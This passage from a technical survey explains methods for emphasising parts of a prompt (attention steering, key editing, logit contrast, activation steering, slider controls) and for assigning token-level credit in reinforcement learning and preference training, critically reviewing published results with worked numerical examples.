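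Later methods are meant to be gentler. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) adds attention to the marked text only when its share falls below a target, and adds more when the shortfall is larger. In its demonstration, a target of 10% was enough to make a model follow instructions it had previously failed to follow, while an extreme target produced incoherent text. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies attention to the instruction by the same constant in every head. Across 15 tasks, it matched or beat the other steering methods and plain instructions. This seems to contradict the PASTA result on steering all heads, but the size of the factor may explain the difference, since PASTA's factor of 100 is extreme.

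Software can also do the marking. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) uses program analysis to find the statements that affect a program's output. An obfuscation tool had made the test code hard to read without changing its behaviour, which lowered one small model's accuracy at predicting the output from 76% to 64%. Steering recovered much of the loss across the models tested. The steered models also wrote longer reasoning, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than better focus.

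### Editing the keys instead

PASTA is awkward to run on long prompts. FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation, computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of attention weights. PASTA needs that table because it changes the weights after the model has computed them. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the table has 16 million entries per head.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid the table by editing the keys of the marked tokens beforehand. In simplified form, their method, SEKA, replaces each marked key with

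$$k'_j = k_j + g\,P k_j$$

where $g$ sets the strength and $P$ is a matrix that keeps only the part of the key lying along certain directions. The score before the softmax then gains an extra term, $g\, q_i \cdot P k_j / \sqrt{d}$, and FlashAttention can carry on as usual with the edited keys. Unlike PASTA's fixed factor, the extra term depends on the query, so the boost differs from one position to the next.

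Li and colleagues found the directions by pairing each passage with a question that made a certain phrase relevant, then with one that didn't, and recording the phrase's keys each time. In some heads, the keys shifted in a consistent direction. They extracted $P$ from this data using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a table of numbers. The full method adds a second matrix, built from the passages with irrelevant questions. SEKA steers only the heads where the keys shifted by more than a threshold. A variant, AdaSEKA, learns directions from four datasets and mixes them to suit each prompt.

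On the old-fact, new-fact task, random directions worked almost as well as the learned ones. Qwen3-4B scored 45% without steering, 99% with SEKA and 95% with random directions in the same heads. The choice of heads mattered more on the pronoun task, where random directions without head selection cut the stricter of two scores from 91% to 37%.

They also tried SEKA on language models' tendency to miss information in the middle of a long prompt. Each prompt had 30 passages, and only one contained the answer. Marking a broad middle stretch of passages raised accuracy for answers there, but marking all 30 could make the tendency slightly worse.

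### Comparing the logits with and without a phrase

Selective prompt anchoring, or SPA, leaves attention alone. Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, run the model twice at each step, once normally and once with the marked text masked out. If $z$ and $z^{\text{mask}}$ are the two sets of logits, the new logits are

$$z' = z + (\omega - 1)(z - z^{\text{mask}})$$

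At $\omega = 1$, nothing changes. In the earlier deletion example, the model gave "14" a probability of 90% with the date in the draft and 5% without it. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, $\omega = 1.25$ raises the 90% to 97%. If a word's logit barely depends on the date, that logit barely changes.

Tian and Zhang designed SPA for code. They found that the share of attention on the prompt falls as a model writes more code, and suspected that this causes the model to miss requirements. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, SPA raised the share of tasks solved by one 6.7-billion-parameter model from 76% to 88.5%. The 33-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 82% without SPA. Gains averaged 1 point for the shortest third of prompts and 12 points for the longest third. This fits their explanation, but the long prompts also left far more room for improvement.

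SPA normally runs only after the model's first program has failed a test case. This favors SPA in the main reported results, because it adds a second attempt at failed problems without replacing any program that passed. The gain on HumanEval averages about 7 points across six models under that rule, and 4.7 points when no test cases are available.

With SPA, marking the individual tokens that human programmers had picked out as important raised HumanEval scores by 3.7 points, less than marking the whole plain-language description (5.5) or the entire prompt (4.8). Tian and Zhang suggest that different words matter to a model at different steps, and that it also relies on separators and other tokens that people would never mark.

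Li and colleagues compared all three methods on Qwen3-8B. The scores are percentages, and the times are for prompts averaging about 4,400 tokens.

| Method | New fact over old | Occupation | Pronouns | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 39.0 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 0.55 |
| Asterisks around the text | 56.2 | 80.6 | 98.1 | not given |
| PASTA | 92.7 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 1.58 |
| SPA | 69.3 | 37.0 | 72.6 | 5.87 |
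| SEKA | 99.1 | 88.7 | 98.6 | 0.58 |
| AdaSEKA | 99.0 | 88.5 | 99.7 | 0.82 |

PASTA also added 23 GB to peak memory when running ten prompts at once, while SEKA added 0.03 GB.

Tian and Zhang reported nearly the reverse for PASTA and SPA. In their tests, SPA gained 7.7 points and PASTA 1.2, and SPA took a fifth of the time. The two comparisons used different tasks and measured time differently. Tian and Zhang spread the time for PASTA's head search over the tasks, while SPA was slow in the newer comparison because it couldn't process prompts in batches. Each team ranked its own method first, so neither ranking should count for much on a task like the clerk's.

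Emphasizing text with plain asterisks may also work better than early results suggested. In 2023, asterisks cut LLaMA-7B's share of valid JSON from 60% to 19%. On Qwen3-14B, they raised occupation accuracy from 85% to 91%, slightly above both PASTA and SEKA. They helped little when old and new facts conflicted, and steering did much better there.

Even there, the score only measures whether the new fact is more probable than the old one. Li and colleagues had to fix the pronoun score because the original could reward an empty reply. None of these benchmarks used readers to judge whether the marked phrase stood out in the finished text, as the clerk wanted it to.

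### Adding a direction to the hidden states

Warmth isn't a phrase in the draft, so there may be nothing to mark. Activation steering deals with such attributes by adding a vector to the hidden states:

$$h'_t = h_t + \epsilon v$$

The vector $v$ represents the attribute, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. A negative $\epsilon$ suppresses the attribute. To find $v$, developers run the model on prompts with and without a prefix that evokes the attribute and look for the direction that separates the two sets of hidden states. The simplest choice for $v$ is the difference between the averages of the two sets.

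Every token has its own hidden state, and how well a steering vector works depends heavily on which token's state it comes from. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested this on 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared four tokens that end every prompt, which are part of the formatting that introduces the assistant's turn. Vectors from the first token worked for 75% of fears, and vectors from the third for about 10%. For moods, vectors from the first worked for 73% and vectors from the third for 99%.

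Four tokens and 32 layers allow $4^{32}$ combinations, too many to try, so the method picked, in each layer, the token with the most attention on the prefix. This raised the share of concepts that could be steered to 78%, from 49% with an earlier method's fixed token. Replacing yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention on the prefix, and steering only layers where that attention was significantly high, raised the share to about 95%. A concept counted as steered if the responses expressed it, so these percentages measure control, and attention was used only to find the vector.

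The result suggests that a steering vector is in part a stored copy of what an instruction does to the hidden states. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, make a related idea exact for a single attention head. Suppose adding one word to a prompt gives the head a new token with unnormalised weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$, next to an existing token with $a_n$ and $v_n$. Changing the existing token can have the same effect if its new weight and value are

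$$a'_n = a_n + a_p, \qquad v'_n = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

If the weights were 2 and 6, the steered token would need a weight of 8 and a value that is one quarter the old value and three quarters the new one. Both sums in the head's weighted average are then the same. One added vector can do this if some direction changes the token's attention score without changing its value.

The proof holds everything else fixed and covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model. When Zhu and Zhu measured the match between them on a 7-billion-parameter model, it got worse as they added more prompt tokens or steered more positions.

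A prompt is applied once, at the start, while activation steering usually continues at every generated token. Prefix steering adds the steering vector at only one or five positions, beginning with the last token of the prompt, and then stops. The tests covered four models and five tasks: safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting a final answer. In one case, the steered model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse a dangerous request without further steering. Formatting was the harder test because the final answer comes only after a stretch of reasoning, but the brief steering still affected its format.

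Steering fewer positions requires more strength. By one approximation, steering at strength 0.1 over 128 positions with equal attention weights is equivalent to steering at strength 12.8 at one of them. Short steering often kept much of the control of continuous steering, with less loss of accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics questions. Ordinary prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting answers in a box. Steering did better on safety and on getting answers in plain text, the latter possibly because the models tend to box their mathematical answers and a request alone doesn't prevent it.

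### Sliders for words in the prompt

All the methods so far leave the user to pick a number such as $\omega$ or $\epsilon$. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang (not the Zhang of PASTA), Liu and colleagues (2026) let users turn phrases in their prompt into on-screen controls. In "Write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", "funny" can become a slider and "3" a counter. There are also dropdown menus for choices such as the audience, and on-off switches for features such as a table.

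Counters and dropdowns just change the words of the prompt. Sliders and switches work on the probabilities. At each step, the program computes the next-token distribution with the phrase, $p_{\text{with}}$, and without it, $p_{\text{without}}$, and combines them:

$$\log p_\lambda(v) = \log p_{\text{without}}(v) + \lambda\,\big[\log p_{\text{with}}(v) - \log p_{\text{without}}(v)\big]$$

before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. This is SPA's arithmetic, with a deleted phrase in place of a masked one. At $\lambda = 0$ the phrase has no effect, and at 1 the model behaves as it would with the ordinary prompt. The slider goes up to 3 in steps of 0.5. If the word "warm" in the clerk's prompt raises the probability of "sorry" from 10% to 20%, then $\lambda = 2$ makes it 36% and $\lambda = 3$ makes it 56%, again treating all other tokens as one alternative. With several sliders,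 the program adds up their separate effects, although Zhang and colleagues admit that attributes such as "funny" and "professional" can't be fully separated.

Clicking a slider highlights the words it affected. For each token in the output, the program divides the token's probability under the current settings by its probability with that slider at zero. It shows the token in green if the ratio is above 1, meaning the slider made the token more likely, and in red if the ratio is below 1, meaning the slider made it less likely. With "warm" at 3, the ratio for "sorry" would be 5.6. The paper calls this a Shapley attribution, but a Shapley value averages a slider's effect over many combinations of sliders. This method removes the slider from only one combination, so it is closer to deletion-based attribution.

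To check the highlights, they moved one slider at a time and recorded whether each token's probability changed in the direction its highlight implied. It did in 81.0% of cases when they moved the highlight's own slider, and in 60.8% when they moved a different one. Some agreement is built in, since both the ratio and the test depend on changing the same slider. Agreement can still fall short of 100% because the probabilities must sum to 1, so a word that gains at a low setting can lose at a higher one, as "fine" did when "great" overtook it in the earlier classifier example. The check shows that highlights carry some information about their own slider, but it used only the model's probabilities and didn't test whether readers would find the green words funny.

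A separate test measured whether the sliders change the text by the right amount. GPT-5-mini rated the intensity of each attribute from 1 to 7. Moving a slider one step changed the rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.32 for a one-step change in a level written into the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". Agreement between the model and three of the authors was only moderate (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

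Of the evidence here, the user study comes closest to measuring whether the text matched what people meant. Twelve daily users of language models tried to reproduce target texts in an email task and an explanation task, using sliders for one and an ordinary chat for the other, both running on the same model. Each person aimed for three successive versions, each with four required properties, and raters checked the properties without knowing which system had produced the text. The average score was 3.61 out of 4 with the sliders and 3.31 with chat (p = 0.036), or about 90% of the properties compared with 83%.

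Participants' own ratings differed much more. On a 7-point scale, their sense of control averaged 6.25 with the widgets and 4.08 with chat. Their understanding of how a change to the prompt affected the output averaged 6.25 with the widgets and 3.25 with chat. Their ratings for conveying what they wanted averaged 6.00 and 4.75, which was not a statistically significant difference. The widget system also suggested preferences and kept a map of earlier versions, so the differences can't be attributed to the sliders alone. And since the targets were set in advance, a high score means that people could reach a goal they were given. A later session let them write whatever they liked, but nobody scored the results.

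One participant had asked a chat model for a shorter text and complained, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." Participants made 86% of all adjustments with sliders, mostly for tone and other matters of degree. Some had to push a slider to its maximum before they could make sense of the middle settings. Eight of the twelve preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. Three found word-level highlights too fine-grained, in one case because the participant judged tone from the whole text. Another participant discovered from the highlights that a prompt's request to emphasize contributions conflicted with its request to stay factually accurate.

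## How does training give credit to single words?

A shop whose model keeps getting refund dates wrong would rather fix the model than steer every reply. Training can do that, but only if it changes the right words. Suppose the model answers the complaint with "We cancelled order 4471 on 3 March. We will refund £42.50 by 24 March. We cannot refund the delivery fee." The middle sentence is false, because the refund is due on the 14th, and a rater gives the answer a score of −1. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model's parameters then move in the direction

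$$R(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $R$ is the score and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient. With $R = -1$, this step makes all three sentences less likely, including the two true ones. This is the credit assignment problem.

Over many examples, the undeserved penalties partly cancel because true sentences also appear in answers with good scores, but this is slow. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a mismatch between preferences, which apply to whole texts, and training losses, which apply to tokens. The mismatch makes the gradient noisier, so training needs more examples.

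Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, has a partial remedy. A second model, the value model $V$, predicts how much reward is still to come, given the text so far. Each token then gets credit

$$A_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\, \delta_{t'}, \qquad \delta_{t'} = r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are discount factors of at most 1 ($\lambda$ is not the control strength of earlier sections). The term $\delta$ measures how much better or worse things went than predicted. If the value model has learned that a wrong date leads to a bad score, its prediction falls right after "24", and most of the blame lands there. If it hasn't, the bad news comes only with the score at the end, and the true sentence about the delivery fee takes the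 most blame.

### People mark the mistakes

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark the mistakes instead. Their main task was answering ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. They trained a model called T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, then had 15 crowdworkers, selected with a qualification test, annotate its answers to about 3,350 more questions. The workers marked:

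- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text;
- facts that the passages contradicted or didn't support;
- information missing from the answer as a whole.

Two workers seldom marked exactly the same span. They agreed more often on whether a sentence contained a factual error (92%) and whether a sub-sentence, a stretch between commas or semicolons, contained an error of the first kind (83%), though these figures are not corrected for chance. Wu and colleagues therefore attached their rewards to sub-sentences, sentences and whole answers, so even this method does not score single words.

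Each kind of error has its own reward model. The relevance and fact models give each unit +1 for no error and −1 for an error, and the completeness model gives the whole answer a score. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k R_k(x, y, j) - \beta \rho_t$$

Here $R_k(x, y, j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to unit $j$. The score is applied at the unit's last token, $T_j^k$, so the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The weight of the error type is $w_k$, and $\beta\rho_t$ is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

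The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Without the drift penalty, the shop's first sentence would get a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The false second sentence would get 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the third would get 0.8 plus the reward for completeness. PPO then spreads each reward back over earlier tokens. The best $\lambda$ was 0.95, compared with 0.99 for training on a single score. With $\gamma$ at 1, a surprise counts for 36% of its size at a token 20 places earlier when $\lambda$ is 0.95, and 82% when it is 0.99. The true first sentence therefore still gets some blame for the wrong date, but less than it would with the higher $\lambda$.

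For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model with ordinary RLHF, using pairwise preferences from the same workers. The workers then judged answers to 200 test questions. Fine-Grained RLHF produced fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text than ordinary RLHF. Compared with the starting model, ordinary RLHF also reduced factual errors, but it produced more irrelevant or repetitive text. On completeness, workers preferred the fine-grained answer in 19.5% of cases and the ordinary RLHF answer in 9.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

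The two kinds of answer were closer in overall quality. The workers preferred the fine-grained answer in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and the ordinary one in 24.5% (49 wins), and called 45% ties. By a simple sign test, a gap that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time, compared with about 1% for 39 wins to 19. The workers could see the specific improvements they had been trained to look for, but there is only weak evidence that they liked the answers better.

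It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better credit assignment, because ordinary RLHF used a less accurate reward model as well as a coarser signal. Its reward model, trained on overall preferences, picked the preferred answer only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The fact model classified 78% of sentences correctly, and the relevance model 70% of sub-sentences.

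A second experiment separates the two. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, with the same toxicity classifier $\tau$ supplying both kinds of reward. The single reward was $1 - \tau(y)$. The finer version rewarded each sentence $j$ by how much it lowered the toxicity of the text so far:

$$r_j = \tau(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - \tau(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

The sentence rewards for a text add up to the single reward plus a constant, so the main change is when the reward arrives. Average toxicity, taking the worst of four samples per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Fluency was also slightly better with sentence rewards, with a perplexity of 9.8 compared with 11.8 for the single reward. The same classifier gave the rewards and measured toxicity, but this was true for both versions, so the result is good evidence that timing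 matters.

### What happens when one error type counts for more

Wu and colleagues also varied the relevance weight while keeping the others fixed. The scores below come from the reward models.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

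A higher relevance weight produces more false sentences, probably because the model copies less background from the passages. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in direct answers to the question, while background sentences were often copied and so were usually true. A lower relevance weight lets the model add more copied background, which raises the share of true sentences even if the direct answer is no more accurate.

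Removing a reward model altogether made the effect stronger. Without the relevance model, answers averaged 179 in length and consisted largely of copied passages. Without the fact model, answers were direct but often made up. During normal training, the relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose, until the rewards balanced. The weights therefore set a compromise between conflicting goals, which a developer has to find by trial and error.

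### Token rewards from rankings of whole texts

Wu and colleagues wondered whether a model such as GPT-4 could do the marking instead of people. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of AI feedback among later sources of fine-grained rewards. Other work uses no marks and infers each token's credit from a coarser signal.

Yang and colleagues infer it from rankings. They train a model that gives each token a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, then combine the rewards into a score for the whole text. One version uses the average:

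$$S(y) = \frac{C}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and $C$ is the average length of the texts being compared. The token rewards are good if these scores reproduce a known ranking of $K$ texts. Training maximizes the probability

$$P(y^1 \succ \dots \succ y^K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{S(y^k)}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{S(y^i)}}$$

The best text has to beat all the others, the second best has to beat those that remain, and so on. With two texts, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

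If example texts are available, the rewards become token weights in ordinary supervised training. The loss is $-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, with $w_t = r_t / \sum_{t'} r_{t'}$. Tokens with higher rewards therefore have more influence on what the model learns.

Yang and colleagues tested this on summaries of news articles. The rankings came from Meteor, an automatic measure of how closely a summary matches a human-written one, so no person supplied a preference. Twenty people then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. The token-weighted model averaged 3.61, the best of the three comparison methods 3.29, and the human-written summaries 3.88. Replacing the token rewards with one reward per summary lowered the average overlap score with the human-written summaries from 34.4 to 33.1, so at least part of the gain came from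 rewarding individual tokens.

A ranking doesn't determine the token rewards. Swapping the rewards of two tokens leaves the total unchanged, as with the log-ratios in DPO. Finding which token deserves the credit requires patterns across many texts and an assumption about how token rewards combine. Adding rewards instead of averaging them favors longer texts, since 20 tokens at 0.5 add up to more than 10 tokens at 0.8. Taking a soft maximum assumes that a few key tokens make a text good. In the summary tests, averaging worked best and the soft maximum worst.

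The soft maximum did better in another task, where the model had to write five-token prompts to help a second model classify texts. One of the best prompts for film reviews was "guys filmmaker filmmaker rated Grade", which gave 94% accuracy. Training rewarded tokens that helped the classifier, whether or not they meant anything to a reader.

Results on the same task suggest that credit assignment gets harder as texts get longer. The method beat one that used whole-prompt feedback by 2 percentage points on five-token prompts and by 16 points on 20-token prompts. However, the competing method ran on default settings and might have needed more tuning for long prompts.

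In January 2025, Yang and colleagues reported follow-up work that stopped rewarding every token because single tokens were too fine a unit. It instead rewards segments that form a complete unit of meaning. They used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and compared segment rewards with a single reward. Segment rewards raised the model's score from 36.6 to 49.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and from 40.8 to 45.8 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both this method and the one with human marks use units larger than a word.

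### Rewards from a change in probability

For an attribute such as positive sentiment, a classifier can show where the text changed direction. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (a different Li from the one behind SEKA), call their method TOLE. It starts from the Bayes formula for weighted decoding, in which the weight of a token is

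$$\frac{p(a \mid y_{\le t})}{p(a \mid y_{<t})}$$

The denominator only rescales the result in decoding, but it matters in training, which compares tokens at different steps. If the text is already certain to be positive, the next token deserves little credit for a high score. TOLE uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio, and passes it through the logistic function:

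$$r_t = \sigma\big(p(a \mid y_{\le t}) - p(a \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

In "The delivery was not great", the classifier's probability of positive sentiment might be 50% after "was", 20% after "not" and 25% after "great". The change is −0.30 for "not" and +0.05 for "great", which gives rewards of 0.43 and 0.51. A single score of 25% for the whole sentence would give both words the same reward. But a classifier that handles negation badly might raise the probability to 70% after "great" and give that word a large reward.

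Li and colleagues were also concerned that the model would learn merely to score well with the classifier, so they sort the rewards into a few bins and add random noise that keeps each reward within its bin. This preserves the broad order of the rewards but hides their exact values. Without either step, control and variety both got worse.

The tests of TOLE used GPT-2 and 10,000 openings from web pages. The hardest test was to continue a negative opening with positive text. As measured by a separate classifier, TOLE succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 47% for Quark, the better of two methods that reward whole texts. Across all four combinations of opening and target, TOLE averaged 84% and Quark 77%. The separate classifier was not fully independent of the one used for rewards, because the two were trained on different versions of the same collection of film-review sentences.

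Five students also rated the texts from 0 to 10. TOLE averaged 8.2 for matching the requested emotion and Quark averaged 8.0. Both scored 7.0 for fluency, so any advantage readers notice is small.

### Contrasts between two models

TIS-DPO and T-REG, both from 2024, get their token credit from a contrast:

$$\log \frac{\pi^{+}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{-}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In TIS-DPO, $\pi^{+}$ is a model tuned towards preferred responses and $\pi^{-}$ is one tuned towards rejected responses. Tokens that $\pi^{+}$ favors get more weight when they occur in a preferred response and less when they occur in a rejected one. T-REG instead gives a single model two opposing prompts, one asking for a better response and one for a worse, and uses the contrast between them as an extra guide during preference training. DExperts uses the same kind of contrast to change the next-token probabilities,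 whereas TIS-DPO and T-REG use it to change the model itself.

If $\pi^{+}$ gives "sorry" a probability of 20% and $\pi^{-}$ gives it 5%, the contrast is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. Both models may copy the date "14" from the clerk's draft, with probabilities of 90% and 85%, which gives a contrast of only 0.06. The contrast is large for tokens on which good and bad responses tend to differ, so a fact that both usually get right may count for little, however much it matters to the customer.

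TGDPO needs only one extra model, the result of an ordinary DPO run. Let $\hat\rho_t$ be the log-ratio of a token under that finished model, and $\hat r_t = \beta\hat\rho_t$ the token reward it implies. Zhu and colleagues put a weight on every token in the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} (1 + \alpha \hat r_t^{\,w})\, \rho_t^{w} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} (1 - \alpha \hat r_t^{\,l})\, \rho_t^{l} \right)$$

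$\alpha$ sets how strongly the rewards affect the weights, and when $\alpha = 0$ the loss is plain DPO. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token with a reward of 0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one.

This would help the curt reply that lost despite having the right date. If the earlier DPO run had learned to favor "14", the new loss would push that token's probability down 0.8 times as strongly as usual. Zhu and colleagues expect such a token to become more likely, but its weight is still positive, so the loss still directly pushes its probability down.

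The derivation also has a gap. $Z(x)$ cancels in plain DPO, but token weights leave similar terms for every token. Zhu and colleagues drop these terms because they don't depend on the model being trained, and so can't change which of two models does better on a given pair. That is true for one pair, but in an average over a dataset, the terms would affect how much each pair counts, so dropping them can change which model is best.

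Each model wrote five responses per prompt, using prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A reward model ranked the responses, and the top and bottom ones formed a preference pair for training. The researchers compared TGDPO with DPO in four settings, using models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. TGDPO's win rate was 1.7 to 6.2 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 to 4.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, TGDPO scored 3.8 to 7.5 points higher in three settings and 1.3 points lower in the fourth. Language models judge all three benchmarks, so these results give little direct evidence of what human readers prefer.

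TGDPO was also less sensitive to overtraining. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO reached 43.9%.

It is less clear whether the gains come from picking out the right tokens. Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models with win rates of 34.8% and 41.7%. TGDPO reached 42.8% with the weaker model's rewards and 43.9% with the stronger one's. They call this robustness, but it could also mean that the exact rewards don't matter much. In one of these runs, $\beta$ for the rewards was 0.01. By the formula, a token whose probability had tripled would then have a reward of 0.011 and, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, a weight of 1.005. The weights are therefore nearly equal unless some tokens have far larger log-ratios. Running TGDPO with the same weights shuffled among the tokens would test whether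 it matters which tokens get the larger weights.

### When two attributes compete

When a request combines attributes, such as warm and formal, training also needs a weight for each attribute. TOLE uses a small network, the weigher, which takes the model's internal state at each token as input and divides the credit among the classifiers. On restaurant reviews with a requested sentiment and cuisine, the weigher raised cuisine accuracy from 79% to 86% and lowered sentiment accuracy from 94% to 91%, an average gain of 2.6 points. The published table shows a much larger average gain, but its average for the version without the weigher doesn't match the two scores beside it. With verb tense as a third attribute, the weigher raised all three accuracies, including tense from 71% to 90%.

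Li and colleagues train the weigher to maximize the weighted reward on texts that have all the requested attributes. The easiest way to do that is to give each token's weight to whichever classifier scores it highest. Words about cuisine then count towards cuisine, as intended. But a word that makes a reply more formal and less warm may count mostly towards formality, with little weight given to the loss of warmth.

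de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, weight attributes for the text as a whole. They wanted to stop a model from getting stuck on the easier style and never learning the other. Let $p_i$ be a classifier's probability that the text has style $i$, and $L_i = -\log p_i$ its loss. The weight of each style is its share of the total gradient size:

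$$g_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla L_i \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \nabla L_j \rVert}$$

For a classifier with two labels, the gradient with respect to its logits is proportional to $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the text has the desired attribute. An attribute therefore gets more weight when the text is less likely to have it. If a reply is 90% likely to be warm and 30% likely to be formal, the values of $1 - p_i$ are 0.1 and 0.7, so formality gets 87.5% of the weight. As the text becomes more formal, weight moves back to warmth.

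De Langis and colleagues give two inconsistent formulas for the reward. One multiplies each classifier's score by $g_i$. The other uses $g_i(1 - p_i)$, with a minus sign when $p_i$ is below 50%. For a fixed $g_i$, the second formula rewards a barely formal text more than a clearly formal one, so it is unclear which formula the experiments used.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to continue 2,000 short openings. This is the share of continuations with both requested styles, according to the classifiers that had also supplied the rewards:

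| Requested styles | Untrained model | PPLM | Dynamic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, formal | 35.0% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| Positive, informal | 23.9% | 27.8% | 46.0% |
| Negative, formal | 7.0% | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Negative, informal | 34.1% | 34.0% | 60.3% |

Negative and formal text was the rarest combination in both the untrained model's output and the human-written texts, and it remained the hardest to produce. The penalty for drifting from the original model probably contributes, since it discourages text that the original model seldom writes. Attributes can therefore conflict partly because of what the training texts happened to contain. Formal text can be negative, as in the many formal letters that deliver bad news.

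Much of the improvement came without dynamic weights. For negative and informal text, adding the classifiers' probabilities with equal weights produced both styles 38.5% of the time. Replacing each probability with a yes or no (+1 or −1) raised that to 56.8%, and dynamic weighting reached 60.3%. For negative and formal text, the yes-or-no version did about 10 points better on formality, while dynamic weighting did about 8 points better on negativity.

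In a human study with 100 openings, three annotators judged the outputs for each opening. They preferred dynamic weighting to a version that added raw logits, for both style and naturalness, though agreement among them was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 and 0.23, where 1 is perfect). The study did not include the yes-or-no version, which was the closest competitor.

Training for style also changed the factual claims in the models' output. Models trained for different styles completed the same Wikipedia opening with different facts. None of the classifiers checked accuracy, so the reward didn't discourage this. The shop would need a separate reward for accuracy, with enough weight to compete with the rewards for warmth and formality.

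### Paying for marks or guessing the credit

Marking errors took Wu and colleagues' workers about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. At that rate, marking all of the roughly 3,350 answers took about 335 hours and cost around $5,500. Preference judgments took the same time per question but covered four answers (six pairs) instead of one. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. The workers who marked errors could also see a human-written answer, which another project had already paid for. Wu and colleagues say marking shouldn't require one in practice, but they didn't test how well workers do without it.

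Deciding what to mark may take more work than the marking itself. The categories of irrelevance, false facts and missing information suit questions about Wikipedia passages. A shop would need categories for tone and for promises it can't keep, along with instructions, trained workers and new reward models. Methods that infer credit avoid most of this work, though TGDPO needs an extra training run and TOLE needs a classifier for each attribute.

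Mistakes are also easier to find in workers' marks than in inferred rewards. When two workers disagree about a sentence, someone can settle it by checking the passage. There is nothing to check an inferred reward of 0.4 for "sorry" against, and a better benchmark score doesn't show that the reward was right. A small set of marked answers could provide a check. Having two workers each mark 300 answers would cost about $990 at the same rate, and would show how often the inferred weights fall on sentences people consider wrong.

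## How are token weights computed by attribution?

Attribution can supply token weights without people marking the tokens. It measures how much each token contributes to a model's output, and a formula converts that contribution into a training weight.

The choice of weights can change the sign of a preference pair's margin in the DPO loss. For example, at $\beta = 1$, suppose the preferred reply has three tokens, with log-ratios of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, and the rejected reply has two, with 0.2 and 0.1. If every token has a weight of 1, the totals are 0.6 and 0.3, so the margin is 0.3. If the weights are instead 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 for the preferred reply and 0.1 and 1.0 for the rejected one, the totals are −0.21 and 0.12, so the margin is −0.33.

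| | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| Implied chance that people prefer the preferred reply | 57% | 42% |
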